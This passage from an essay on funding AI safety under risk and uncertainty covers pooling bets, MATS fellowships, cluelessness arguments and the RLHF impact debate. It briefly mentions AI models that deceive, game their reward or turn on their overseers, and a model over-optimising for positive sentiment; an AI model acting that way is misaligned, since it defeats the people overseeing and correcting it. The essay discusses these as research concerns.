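She also needs to decide what counts as doing nothing, and Greaves and colleagues assume an answer only for the sake of argument. Suppose a foundation already funds the example bet through a grant that renews automatically, so doing nothing means the grant continues. Cancelling it has a 2% chance of losing the great good (−100) and a 1% chance of avoiding the harm (+30), which scores about −3.96 with r(p) = p². She would therefore refuse to cancel the grant, even though she would also refuse to start it. On the state-of-the-world view she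 would start it and keep it, since the chance of survival is higher with the grant whichever option is the default.

Donors might also defend the difference-making view as a practical shortcut, because they know more about their own projects than about the whole world. This works for many ordinary charities but less well for survival projects, where a donor can see that the shortcut is misleading without knowing much about the world. With r(p) = p², for instance, the example bet improves the world's REU whether the chance of survival is 20% or 90%.

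Rio and Renzo could remain cautious and still avoid their bad result if each considered the difference they make together. Both would then choose the risky project, because together they would be certain to save four lives. But Greaves and colleagues doubt there is a good reason to limit the group to two. If Rio counts Renzo's projects along with his own, he could also count every other funder's, and he would soon be judging his choices by how the whole world turns out.

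## One bet or many, tested on field-building programmes

Rio and Renzo got a bad result because each judged his own project alone. A single funder can make the same mistake by judging her grants one at a time. Pooling means judging many bets by the distribution of their combined total. It can make the three rules lead to the same decision on projects where they would otherwise differ.

### A hundred copies of the example bet

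Suppose a funder takes several independent copies of the example bet, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the others.

| Copies | Expected total | Median total | REU with r(p) = p² | Chance of a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0 | −0.56 | 1% |
| 10 | 17 | 0 | −1.6 | 8% |
| 15 | 25.5 | 0 | just above 0 | 11% |
| 35 | 59.5 | 40 | 15 | 15% |
| 100 | 170 | 170 | 90 | 9% |

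Expected values add up across copies of the bet, but the median stays at 0 until the pool is more likely than not to include a great success. The chance that n copies include none is 0.98^n, which is 50.3% for 34 copies and 49.3% for 35. The median therefore jumps to 40 at 35 copies, and with 100 copies it equals the average. Armstrong relied on the same tendency when he argued that someone who judges by the median would wear a seatbelt because of the many small choices they face over a lifetime.

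REU turns positive because the spread of the total grows more slowly than the total itself. Going from one copy to a hundred multiplies the expected total by 100 but the standard deviation only by ten, from about 14.4 to 144. In a large pool of n copies, r(p) = p² takes roughly 0.56 standard deviations off the average, which gives a simple approximation:

REU ≈ 1.7n − 8.1√n

For 100 copies this gives 89, close to the exact figure of 90. The deduction per bet keeps shrinking, from 0.81 with 100 copies to 0.08 with 10,000, so a cautious funder with a big enough pool behaves almost like one who maximises expected value.

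However, ten copies of the bet score worse than one, because the chance of a net loss rises to 8% while a great success is still unlikely. Pooling therefore doesn't make these grants more attractive to a cautious donor who plans to make only a handful of them in her life.

These results depend on the grants' outcomes being independent. Suppose instead that all hundred teams build tools that rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and that this assumption decides every result. The pool then has a 97% chance of achieving nothing, a 2% chance of +10,000 and a 1% chance of −3,000. Its expected value is still 170, but its median is 0 and its REU is −56, so the rules conflict exactly as they did for a single bet.

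### Samuelson's colleague

Economists have argued about pooling bets since 1963, when Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, described a bet he had offered some colleagues. They would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets because he would then be almost sure to come out ahead.

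Samuelson thought this was a fallacy. He proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would turn down a bet at every level of wealth they might reach during a series of such bets, they must also turn down the series. The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever happened earlier, they would rather skip that bet, so they prefer a series of one to a series of two. They prefer not betting at all to a series of one, and the same reasoning rules out a series of any length.

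The colleague had confused a small chance of loss with a small loss. A hundred bets will probably make money, but they could also lose $10,000. Samuelson pointed out that an insurer that covers twice as many ships likewise doubles its greatest possible loss. It makes each owner safer by dividing the risk among more owners. Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets, each risking $1 to win $2.

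Samuelson's theorem covers only people who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth in the range, a limitation he acknowledged in a footnote. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with maximising expected utility. Whelan (2024) returned to the dispute in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*.

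For a donor with a fixed budget, Samuelson's advice about dividing risks is more useful than his theorem. Suppose she can put all her money into one example bet or buy a hundredth of each of a hundred independent ones. Both have an expected value of 1.7. Dividing the money raises the median from 0 to 1.7 and the REU from −0.56 to +0.90, and her largest possible loss stays at 30. This works only if a hundredth of the money buys a hundredth of the effect, which is more realistic for a share in a large fund than for a hundred tiny grants.

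### Does caution survive a long series?

The colleague's preferences make sense under Buchak's REU. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, one of Samuelson's bets scores −25, three score about +9 and a hundred score roughly +4,150. REU therefore seems to explain preferences that expected utility can't. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) turns this apparent success into an objection to REU.

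Thoma points out that nobody faces a risky choice in isolation. People choose how to travel to work and where to eat lunch hundreds of times, and under REU the assessment of each gamble depends on the others, even when they are unrelated. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² might cycle to work because the train is unreliable if she considers two commutes at a time, but take the train if she considers three.

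Many critics of expected utility recommend resolute choice, which means picking the best overall plan at the outset and sticking to it. A resolute person who considers all the gambles in her life will treat each small one almost as an expected-value maximiser would. Thoma concludes that REU then offers no real alternative for small stakes and fails to justify the everyday caution that made it attractive.

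If a defender let people choose how far ahead to look, the same attitude to risk would support almost any decision, because a risk function doesn't determine which period to use. Take a funder with r(p) = p² who can make ten of the example bets each year. She scores each year's grants at −1.6 if she plans one year at a time, so she makes none of them. If she plans for a decade, she scores the hundred grants together at +90 and makes them all.

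Wilkinson proved in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that, for any continuous risk function, REU will favour the option with the higher expected value if enough other independent gambles follow it. Those gambles needn't resemble the original choice, but their variance has to stay within some limit.

For any fixed number of later gambles, however, some choice has stakes high enough that following REU still means being cautious. Wilkinson's examples of such rare decisions include Truman's use of nuclear weapons and McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. Suppose the funder with a hundred example bets adds one grant that is a thousand times as large, with a 2% chance of +100,000 and a 1% chance of −30,000. The expected value of her pool rises from 170 to 1,870, but its REU falls from +90 to about −460, because the hundred small grants do almost nothing to offset the risk of the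 large one.

Wilkinson also notes that someone with a more extreme risk function can stay cautious through a long series of gambles. In his view, that is the attitude a person needs to be mildly cautious about each decision. Someone who doesn't choose resolutely will become more cautious towards the end of her life, when few gambles remain.

Wilkinson's reply seems right about the choices that matter most here. Thoma's argument is strong against a funder who rejects hundreds of small, unrelated grants one by one, but it is little help with a grant large enough to outweigh everything else she does. It also depends on the series of grants continuing, and a project that helps to cause human extinction would end the series, leaving no later successes to make up for the loss.

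### A pool that everyone is already in

A donor who makes only one gift in her life might still be in a similar position to someone who makes many bets, because she doesn't know how good the rest of the world is. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, calls this background uncertainty and shows that enough of it can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant.

His basic example is a gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and causing one death. On its own, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death. The comparison changes when the unknown value of everything else in the world is included and each option is judged by its chance of bringing the total up to a given target. If the rest of the world falls short of the target by up to two lives, winning the gamble lifts the total to the target. If the rest of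 the world exceeds it by less than one life, losing the gamble puts the total below it. As long as nearby levels of background value are about equally likely, the first situation is about twice as likely as the second, so the gamble improves the odds of reaching every target.

This can require only modest uncertainty. Tarsney assumes a donor who is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of some central figure. The gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive once the chance of saving two lives passes 25%, and it becomes stochastically dominant at about 25.2%.

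With the same type of distribution (a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve), the example bet stochastically dominates doing nothing once the 95% range extends about 83 units either side of the centre, which is less than the value of one great success. REU respects stochastic dominance, so someone who applies it to the whole world must then prefer taking the bet, however cautious she is. Taking the bet also slightly raises the median value of the world.

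Long shots and bets with nearly even odds of good and harm need far more background uncertainty to dominate. When Tarsney replaces the two lives with 2,000, the expected value turns positive at a 0.025% chance of success, but the gamble dominates only above about 0.3%. For any given amount of background uncertainty, a gamble with a small enough chance of success can't dominate, however large the prize. Tarsney welcomes this because he thinks people may take such gambles but don't have to. If the example bet's 3% chance of an effect splits 51/49 between good and harm of equal size, the 95% range has to extend about 7,500 units either side, about ninety times as far as before.

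The result also has two limits that matter for AI safety. It helps only a donor who cares how good the world is, since a donor who counts only the difference she makes ignores the background. It also assumes that the background is independent of the project. A tool for catching deceptive AI systems does its good in worlds that were heading for disaster, so its effect depends on the background. That dependence favours the tool, as the survival example showed, but it could count against a project that does most of its harm where things were already going badly.

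### Whose pool counts

If a donor makes five independent gifts in her life, each with the odds of the example bet, together they have a median of 0 and an REU of −1.8. If a fund makes a hundred such gifts, they have a median of +170 and an REU of +90. The same gift can therefore look reckless for the donor but prudent for the fund.

Adding a 101st bet to the fund's hundred raises the pool's REU by about 1.3, although the bet scores −0.56 alone. So a cautious donor has good reason to give through a large fund, or to act as if she were part of one. But she can count the fund's other grants only if she cares about what the fund achieves as a whole. If she wants her own money to do no harm, other donors' successes don't reduce her risk.

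Pooling also adds up benefits and harms that may fall on different people. In a hundred of the example bets, one on average fails harmfully, and the people it harms might gain nothing from the two great successes. This matters less for extinction risk, because nearly everyone alive shares both the danger and the protection.

A bigger pool is not always safer, either. With Karnofsky's 51/49 odds and harm as large as the good, a funder using r(p) = p² would need about 26,500 independent bets before the REU turned positive. No AI safety fund has nearly that many, and a pool covering the whole field would include many projects that depend on the same ideas. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, repeat a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", shaped by a small community with shared habits of thought. If that is accurate, the field has fewer independent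 bets than it has projects.

### What a fellowship buys

Field-building programmes are a good test of pooling because they make the same kind of bet on hundreds of people. MATS, one of the best documented, is a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers. It reported in a 2026 announcement that it had trained more than 500 people.

MATS says each summer 2026 fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for twelve weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing budgets would cost about $3.2 million before any other expenses. It says the ten-week autumn programme offers each fellow $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing, or roughly $30,000 in total. BlueDot's grants are much cheaper bets on individuals, at around $7,200 each.

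Among MATS alumni who graduated before 2025, 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. At $27,000 per participant, the cost would be about $34,000 for each alum working in the field and $270,000 for each founder. These figures are too low because they leave out housing and staff. They also include people who would have entered the field anyway. In a 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend.

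Seventy-two alumni of the first four programmes, or 46%, answered that survey. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities. MATS later heard from two more who did. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment, and the third was at an incubator for safety startups.

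The people who answered may not be typical. According to an analysis of a later MATS survey, which received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part. Alumni who had left to build more capable models would have less reason to fill in the form, so the true share could be well above 1.4%.

Counting people by job title also misses some of the movement towards AI companies. An unofficial guide, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, reports that over 40% of the programme's first group of fellows joined Anthropic full-time. Even if they all do safety work there, that work could make the company's products easier to sell, so counting them as safety researchers doesn't show whether they slow down dangerous AI or speed it up.

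The big successes come from a few people. One respondent in 2024 wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus, another research group, thought that something like their agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Citations are similarly concentrated. By early 2026 fellows had co-written over 150 papers with more than 7,400 citations, an average of about 49 per paper. But MATS's h-index was 37, so at most 37 of those papers had more than 37 citations, and roughly three-quarters were below the average.

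One MATS participant wrote that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and put the chance that this change had done good at under 70%.

### One fellow, one cohort, the whole programme

Fellowships are safe bets if they are judged only by the careers they produce. If each fellow has an 80% chance of working in AI safety, the median outcome for a single fellow is a career in the field, and a cohort of 120 will almost certainly produce between 83 and 109 of these careers, provided the fellows' outcomes are independent. Fellowships therefore pass all three rules, as long as each career is worth more than it costs.

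But careers are only a means to making AI safer, and whether they do that depends partly on things the fellows share. Their job offers, health and talent are mostly independent of one another, but they all trained in the same research approach, so the value of their work depends on whether that approach works. It also depends on whether a larger supply of skilled researchers speeds up AI, and whether speeding it up is dangerous.

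The field's early history includes an example of a shared outcome. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's organisation. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. If that introduction sped up the race to build powerful AI, it affected the value of everything else the field did.

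To see how much this sharing matters, suppose each fellow has an independent 3% chance of having a large influence, perhaps through a key discovery or a new organisation. The programme's general approach has a two-in-three chance of being sound. If it is, each influential fellow has an effect of +100, and otherwise each has an effect of −30. Any one fellow is still the example bet, but now all the influential fellows help or harm together. The table compares this case with one where the fellows' results are independent and one where they all depend on a single cause.

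| Group | What the fellows share | Expected value | Median | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fellow | – | 1.7 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Cohort of 100 | Nothing | 170 | 170 | 90 |
| Cohort of 100 | Whether influence helps or harms | 170 | 200 | 38 |
| Cohort of 100 | Everything | 170 | 0 | −56 |
| Programme of 500 | Nothing | 850 | 840 | 670 |
| Programme of 500 | Whether influence helps or harms | 850 | 1,200 | 310 |
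| Programme of 500 | Everything | 850 | 0 | −280 |

In the middle case all three rules favour funding a cohort or the whole programme, even though two of them don't favour funding one fellow. But the REU levels off at around half the expected value, because however many fellows the programme trains, there is still about a one-in-three chance that their combined influence is harmful. The median has the opposite fault. It rises above the expected value because the good case is more likely than the bad one, and it would stay there even if the harm were ten times as large.

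MATS probably lies between the first two cases on most questions. Its summer 2026 cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, working on theory, experiments, policy and computing infrastructure, so one failed idea wouldn't ruin all their work. If the programme of 500 divided its fellows equally among ten approaches, each with an independent two-in-three chance of being sound, its REU would rise from 310 to about 610. A cautious funder should therefore consider the variety of a programme's research as much as its size. Variety helps less against the risk of speeding up AI, since fellows on every track could add to that risk.

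The odds matter even more. If the fellows' influence has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, the programme's expected value drops to +30. The median is +800, which would seem to strongly favour funding it, but the REU is about −830. Dividing the fellows among ten independent approaches raises the REU only to about −310, so a cautious funder who accepted Karnofsky's odds would still turn the programme down.

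## When the chance of harm has no agreed number, tested on research into human feedback

All three rules need probabilities, and informed people disagree widely about the probability of doing harm. For example, a cautious funder's decision about a fellowship programme depends on whether its odds of doing good are closer to two in three or to 51/49, which nobody has measured.

The example bet shows how much can depend on that one figure. Keep its 2% chance of great good (+100) and let the chance of harm (−30) vary:

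| Chance of harm | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +1.85 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 1% | +1.70 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 5% | +0.50 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 6.7% | 0 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.00 | −5.7 | 0 |

If a funder can only narrow the chance of harm to between 0.5% and 10%, the expected value could be anywhere from +1.85 to −1.

A track record would narrow that range quickly if harm were easy to see. Across fifty such projects, the chance of no harmful failure is 78% if each has a 0.5% chance of one, and about 0.5% if each has a 10% chance. But some of the worst harms, such as making dangerous AI arrive sooner, might not appear for decades, and people would still argue about who caused them.

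### Three ways to handle a range

The simplest response is to use a best guess for the chance of harm. A funder who spreads her belief evenly from 0.5% to 10% has an average of 5.25%, which gives the bet an expected value of about +0.43. If she thinks in ratios instead, so that 0.5% to 1% seems as likely as 5% to 10%, her average is about 3.2% and the expected value is about +1.05. She takes the bet in both cases, but a funder who puts two-thirds of her belief on 10% and the rest on 0.5% gets an expected value of −0.05 and turns it down.

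Another response is ambiguity aversion, which means rating an option lower because its probabilities are poorly known. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones than on an urn with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose the colour. One way to apply ambiguity aversion is to take a weighted average of the best and worst expected values in the range, with extra weight on the worst. The example bet breaks even when the worst value gets about 65% of the weight. Laura Duffy used a similar idea when she gave her worst estimates extra weight in scoring existential-risk projects.

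People who use imprecise probabilities keep every probability that their evidence allows, a set that philosophers call a representor. They often combine it with the maximality rule, which ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Under this rule, the example bet ranks above doing nothing if the chance of harm runs from 0.5% to 6%, but neither option ranks above the other if it runs from 0.5% to 7%.

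This differs from a tie, which any small bonus would break. If the funder adds a guaranteed +0.1 to the bet, its expected value runs from −0.9 to +1.95, and the rule still gives no ranking.

In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses maximality to argue that we may have no idea which actions do the most good in the long run. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that he doesn't directly argue that maximality is better than trusting one's intuition. A funder who trusted a mild hunch in favour of the example bet would take it, but maximality would give her no reason to.

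### The unawareness argument

So far only one number has been in doubt. In a 2025 series of essays, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that the trouble goes much deeper, because many of the consequences that matter haven't occurred to anyone in any detail. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated the argument with three premises:

- The normative premise is about what would justify preferring A to B on impartial altruistic grounds. We need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems sensible.
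- The conceptual premise is that if we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no such reason. Any precise expected value would be arbitrary, and so would a best guess about which option is better.
- The empirical premise is that our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions really is that coarse.

He concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

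His worked example is AI control, which means measures to stop AI systems from doing damage even if their aims are harmful. In one set of guesses, the work makes a future run by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely. It makes a future run by benevolent humans 1 point more likely and one run by malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and the rest goes to futures worth 0. If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7, the benevolent one 2 and the malevolent one −0.2, the total is:

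(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) = +0.0058

If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the total drops to −0.0122, even though the work has the same effect on who controls the future.

Many people would reject a set of guesses in which benevolent humans do worse than rogue AI. DiGiovanni would reply that humans might reflect less than AI systems before fixing their values permanently, and that we can't say how likely this is without picking a number arbitrarily. So the dispute is partly about which guesses belong in the set. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA*, a 2026 question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni was asked for a standard for deciding this and said he had no complete one. He suggests setting probabilities in the usual way, and including all the candidates whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary.

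The empirical premise also rests on history. DiGiovanni thinks altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that showed an apparently good project to be bad, so they will probably discover more. His clearest example is persuading people to eat less beef. They may eat more small animals instead, such as chickens, and many more animals then suffer.

Ben West, who questioned him in the same session, doubted this record. West recalled people discussing the small-animal problem many years ago, and someone telling him in 2015 that an early AI safety organisation did net harm by drawing attention to AI. He thought people had misjudged risks they already knew about, and that most later work had refined old considerations instead of finding new ones. DiGiovanni answered that people gave these risks too little weight because they knew about them only in outline and not how they would come about.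 This makes the premise easier to defend but less striking, because badly estimated risks are an ordinary problem for funders and more research might help.

### Replies from critics

DiGiovanni thinks we can't assume that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, because having no idea whether they are good or bad overall is different from having equally strong reasons to expect either. If we discovered a new way for a project to backfire, we would also change our minds about what else we might be missing, so we could no longer assume that the remaining unknown effects balance perfectly.

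Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out that we are also unaware of many things when we make everyday decisions, yet nobody concludes that we are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that the degree of unawareness matters. We can compare two options when every reasonable way of filling in the missing details gives the same result. That is usually true of choosing lunch, and he thinks it isn't true of the whole future. His answer is fair, but it means the argument weakens as a donor narrows what she counts. A donor who cares only about people alive over the next few decades can compare her options much better than one who counts the whole future.

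In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good effectively, held a competition for critiques of the argument. First prize went to Thornley (2026), for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Elliott Thornley imagines a claim so uncertain that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. A person can choose one of three options:

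- save 100 lives if the claim is true
- save 100 lives if it is false
- save one life for certain

Neither bet is better than saving one life for certain under every admissible probability, so neither ranks above it under maximality. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the bets, she saves 50 lives on average whatever the claim's probability, which is better than saving one. So some impartial comparisons are justified even by DiGiovanni's own standards.

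Thornley extends this with a theorem. Under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best under any admissible probability, some random mixture of the other options is better under every admissible probability. He therefore advises clueless people to avoid such options and to choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one admissible probability. In practice, they can use the probabilities they would name if forced to.

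Thornley's rule doesn't settle the example bet, because it permits both taking the bet, which is best if the chance of harm is 0.5%, and doing nothing, which is best if the chance is 10%. Tossing a coin between them only halves the range. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, raised a related worry that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one admissible set of probabilities but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley also conceded in the comments that his quick test for ruling out options, which compares each with slight variations on it, doesn't work.

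Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, criticises maximality itself. Suppose an action's effect could be anything from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group of people. Maximality doesn't rank the action above doing nothing, because it might add that nanosecond. But if a tiny piece of new evidence ruled out that possibility, maximality would suddenly rank the action first.

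Magnus Vinding would let justification come in degrees. When a range of expected values includes zero, one simple measure takes the part above zero, subtracts the part below, and divides by the whole range. For the example bet this gives:

(1.85 − 1) / 2.85 ≈ +0.30

The scale runs from −1 to +1, so the bet has modest support. But the score depends heavily on where the range ends. If the chance of harm could be as high as 15%, the worst expected value is −2.5 and the score falls to about −0.15. DiGiovanni focuses on this weakness in his answer. Once he accounts for unawareness, he sees no reason to think the top of the range is further from zero than the bottom.

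Vinding's objection to the sudden jump is convincing, and his measure suits a funder who trusts her range, but it can't help her find that range. Clifton also objects that when the measure is extended to compare two uncertain options, adding the same background consequences to both can reverse the result.

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tested the practical consequences with simulations. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. Each simulated decision-maker could try any of ten projects of unknown value, or do nothing, over 500 rounds. One that acted only if a project looked good in the worst case never acted in 300 runs, so it learned nothing. Another had the same imprecise beliefs but picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out. It did about as well as one with precise probabilities (670 against 661), because acting showed which projects worked.

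But when the simulation gave no feedback, choosing by a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He also doubted that people could learn enough to matter, because finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that could reverse the verdict, and because nobody knows how much time is left. AI safety lies between the simulations with and without feedback, since researchers can quickly learn whether a technique works on today's models but can't observe whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

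Another prizewinning entry proposes setting aside the people whose prospects we can't assess and favouring an action that is better for someone and worse for no one. That could support helping people now. But DiGiovanni doubts it would guide action, because donations are probably good for some distant future people and bad for others.

The competition drew 76 essays. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported that the three judges had not significantly changed their minds and had withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so their verdict isn't independent evidence that the argument withstood criticism. The replies do show that it is hard to get from "we can't rank these options" to any particular choice, including doing nothing.

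### Caution and medians don't escape

A donor can't always avoid this problem by switching from expected value to REU. In the table at the start of this section, REU and the median gave steady verdicts while expected value changed sign, but the table held the chance of success at 2%. If the chance of harm is 0.5%, REU turns positive once the chance of success passes about 5.5%. A funder who can't rule out a 10% chance of success and a 0.5% chance of harm has to consider a score of +0.70 as well as the −5.7, so REU no longer gives her a clear answer.

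REU is just as unstable when applied to the whole world. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of survival, the bet raises the world's REU by 3.3 if the chance of harm is 0.5% and lowers it by 1.8 if it is 10%.

A median of 0 is reasonable for a project's effect on whether a catastrophe happens this century, but DiGiovanni's argument concerns all the project's consequences, however far in the future. Almost any grant changes who meets whom, and eventually who is born, so its total effect is very unlikely to be exactly zero. The median is then positive only if the grant is more likely to do good than harm, and a donor who can only say that her chance of doing good is between 45% and 55% doesn't know whether that's true.

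DiGiovanni was asked whether his first premise depends on expected value, and said that another way of combining the consequences would also work. Someone would still have to specify that method and explain why it favours one action.

Pooling many bets doesn't help much either, because a funder's uncertainty about how often they backfire applies to all of them. A hundred copies of the example bet have an expected total of +185 if the chance of harm is 0.5%, and −100 if it is 10%.

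### How human feedback became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test case because it is among the most influential pieces of alignment research, and people who know it well disagree about whether it did good. In RLHF, people compare or score a sample of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings.

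Paul Christiano first wrote about learning from human feedback in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. At the time, many researchers thought it would take too many human judgments to be practical. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained that he wanted to show the basic version could work so that people would start on its deeper problems. One is that people can't always tell whether an answer is good. Another is that a model might behave well until it has the chance to do serious damage.

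He thinks the early work did real good. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. Researchers can also learn more from watching a working system fail than from predicting its failures. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells one of his examples, in which OpenAI trained a model to produce text with positive sentiment and it ended up describing wedding parties whatever the prompt. The *Compendium* uses this to show how such training can push a model hard towards a single goal.

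In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Analysts at the bank UBS said they could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster.

### Did it speed up AI?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued against the research in the comments on Christiano's essay. He said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and raised his estimate of the impact by half after seeing the user figures. He also recalled warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI products.

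Christiano thought a free, convenient chat window and unnoticed progress in the underlying models were mainly what had impressed people. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. He also expected commercial teams would have developed RLHF before long.

Two comparisons bear on this, but both have weaknesses. OpenAI had trained one version of its model to imitate highly rated answers, and the next with reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the improvement modest, but other commenters noted that OpenAI might also have changed the underlying data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, or Sydney, which launched in early 2023 and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. If Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, then RLHF had made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But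 his account of how Microsoft trained the chatbot relied on another commenter's guesses.

Their estimates of the overall effect were closer than you might expect from their argument. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by only a few days. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as damaging as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building powerful general systems. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

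As a rough estimate, suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point (an invented figure). Losing one to four weeks of preparation then adds 0.02 to 0.08 points of risk. Multiplying the one or two weeks from extra investment by Habryka's three to five gives three to ten weeks, or about 0.06 to 0.19 points. RLHF research is responsible for only part of either figure. If it improved later safety work enough to lower the risk by 0.2 points, it reduced risk overall, even on the higher estimate. This calculation leaves out the small chance of a much worse race, which could still outweigh that benefit.

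One commenter thought Christiano's defence undermined itself, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did no good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter a great deal. That is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the good. If commercial teams would have caught up within a year, judging his work means comparing what safety researchers did with that year to what the companies did with it.

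Christiano never presented RLHF as a full solution. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties, and he thought it was an open question how likely models were to become deceptive despite simple countermeasures. He wanted researchers to produce such failures in the laboratory and study them, including models that turn on their overseers after learning to game their reward.

Much of the benefit he claims for the early work therefore depends on whether it helps people solve these harder problems. He believes it already has, but he gives no measure of how much. Habryka's side still needs to show that chatbots would have taken off much later without RLHF.

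### Two readings, three rules

Better evidence could settle some of this. OpenAI's internal records might show how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from RLHF, and whether a product team was about to develop RLHF independently. Researchers could also trace which later safety techniques depended on it. RLHF probably did good if it brought chatbots forward by a few weeks and safety research by a year or more, but it probably did harm if it brought chatbots forward by a year and later safety work hardly depended on it.

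Other facts may never be known. Nobody can observe how the race would have gone without ChatGPT. Christiano thinks it plausible that an early shock also helped by giving governments and the public more time to react. Nobody knows whether RLHF makes models safer or mainly makes their faults harder to see. Christiano doubts that it hides problems for long, since researchers can still train models without it.

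The figures below are invented to represent the two sides. Great good (+100) means the research prevents a catastrophe, and harm (−100) means it causes one. The optimistic reading has a 3% chance of great good and a 0.5% chance of harm, while the pessimistic reading has a 1% chance of great good and a 2% chance of harm. In the whole-world row, survival is worth 1,000 and has a starting chance of 90%, which great good raises by 10 percentage points and harm lowers by 10.

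| Rule | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +2.5 | −1.0 |
| REU of the difference made, r(p) = p² | −0.91 | −3.95 |
| Change in the world's REU, r(p) = p² | +4.5 | −1.8 |
| Median of the difference made | 0 | 0 |

A funder who thinks the two readings equally likely gets an expected value of +0.75 and supports the research. An ambiguity-averse funder opposes it if she puts more than about 71% of the weight on the pessimistic reading. Maximality doesn't rank the research against doing nothing. A funder who is cautious about the difference she makes rejects it on both readings, even though it makes the world safer on the optimistic one. The median is the same on both readings.

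A funder today can't undo RLHF, but she can change the odds of good and harm by choosing which follow-up work to support. Christiano warned in 2023 that improving RLHF isn't automatically good for safety. He favoured work on failures too rare to show up in ordinary training, on tasks where people can't judge the answers, and on models that have information their answers to users leave out. Some of that work would also improve products, so before paying for it, a funder could ask whether a company would do it within a few months for commercial reasons. If so, her grant would add little good or harm, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

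## A single large grant: Open Philanthropy and OpenAI in 2017

The 2017 grant to OpenAI is easier to judge than the development of human feedback into a product, because one funder made the grant and published its reasons. Human feedback became a product through many people's work over several years, so there is no single decision to judge. That March, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, $10 million a year for three years, or $30 million in total. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

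### What the money was for

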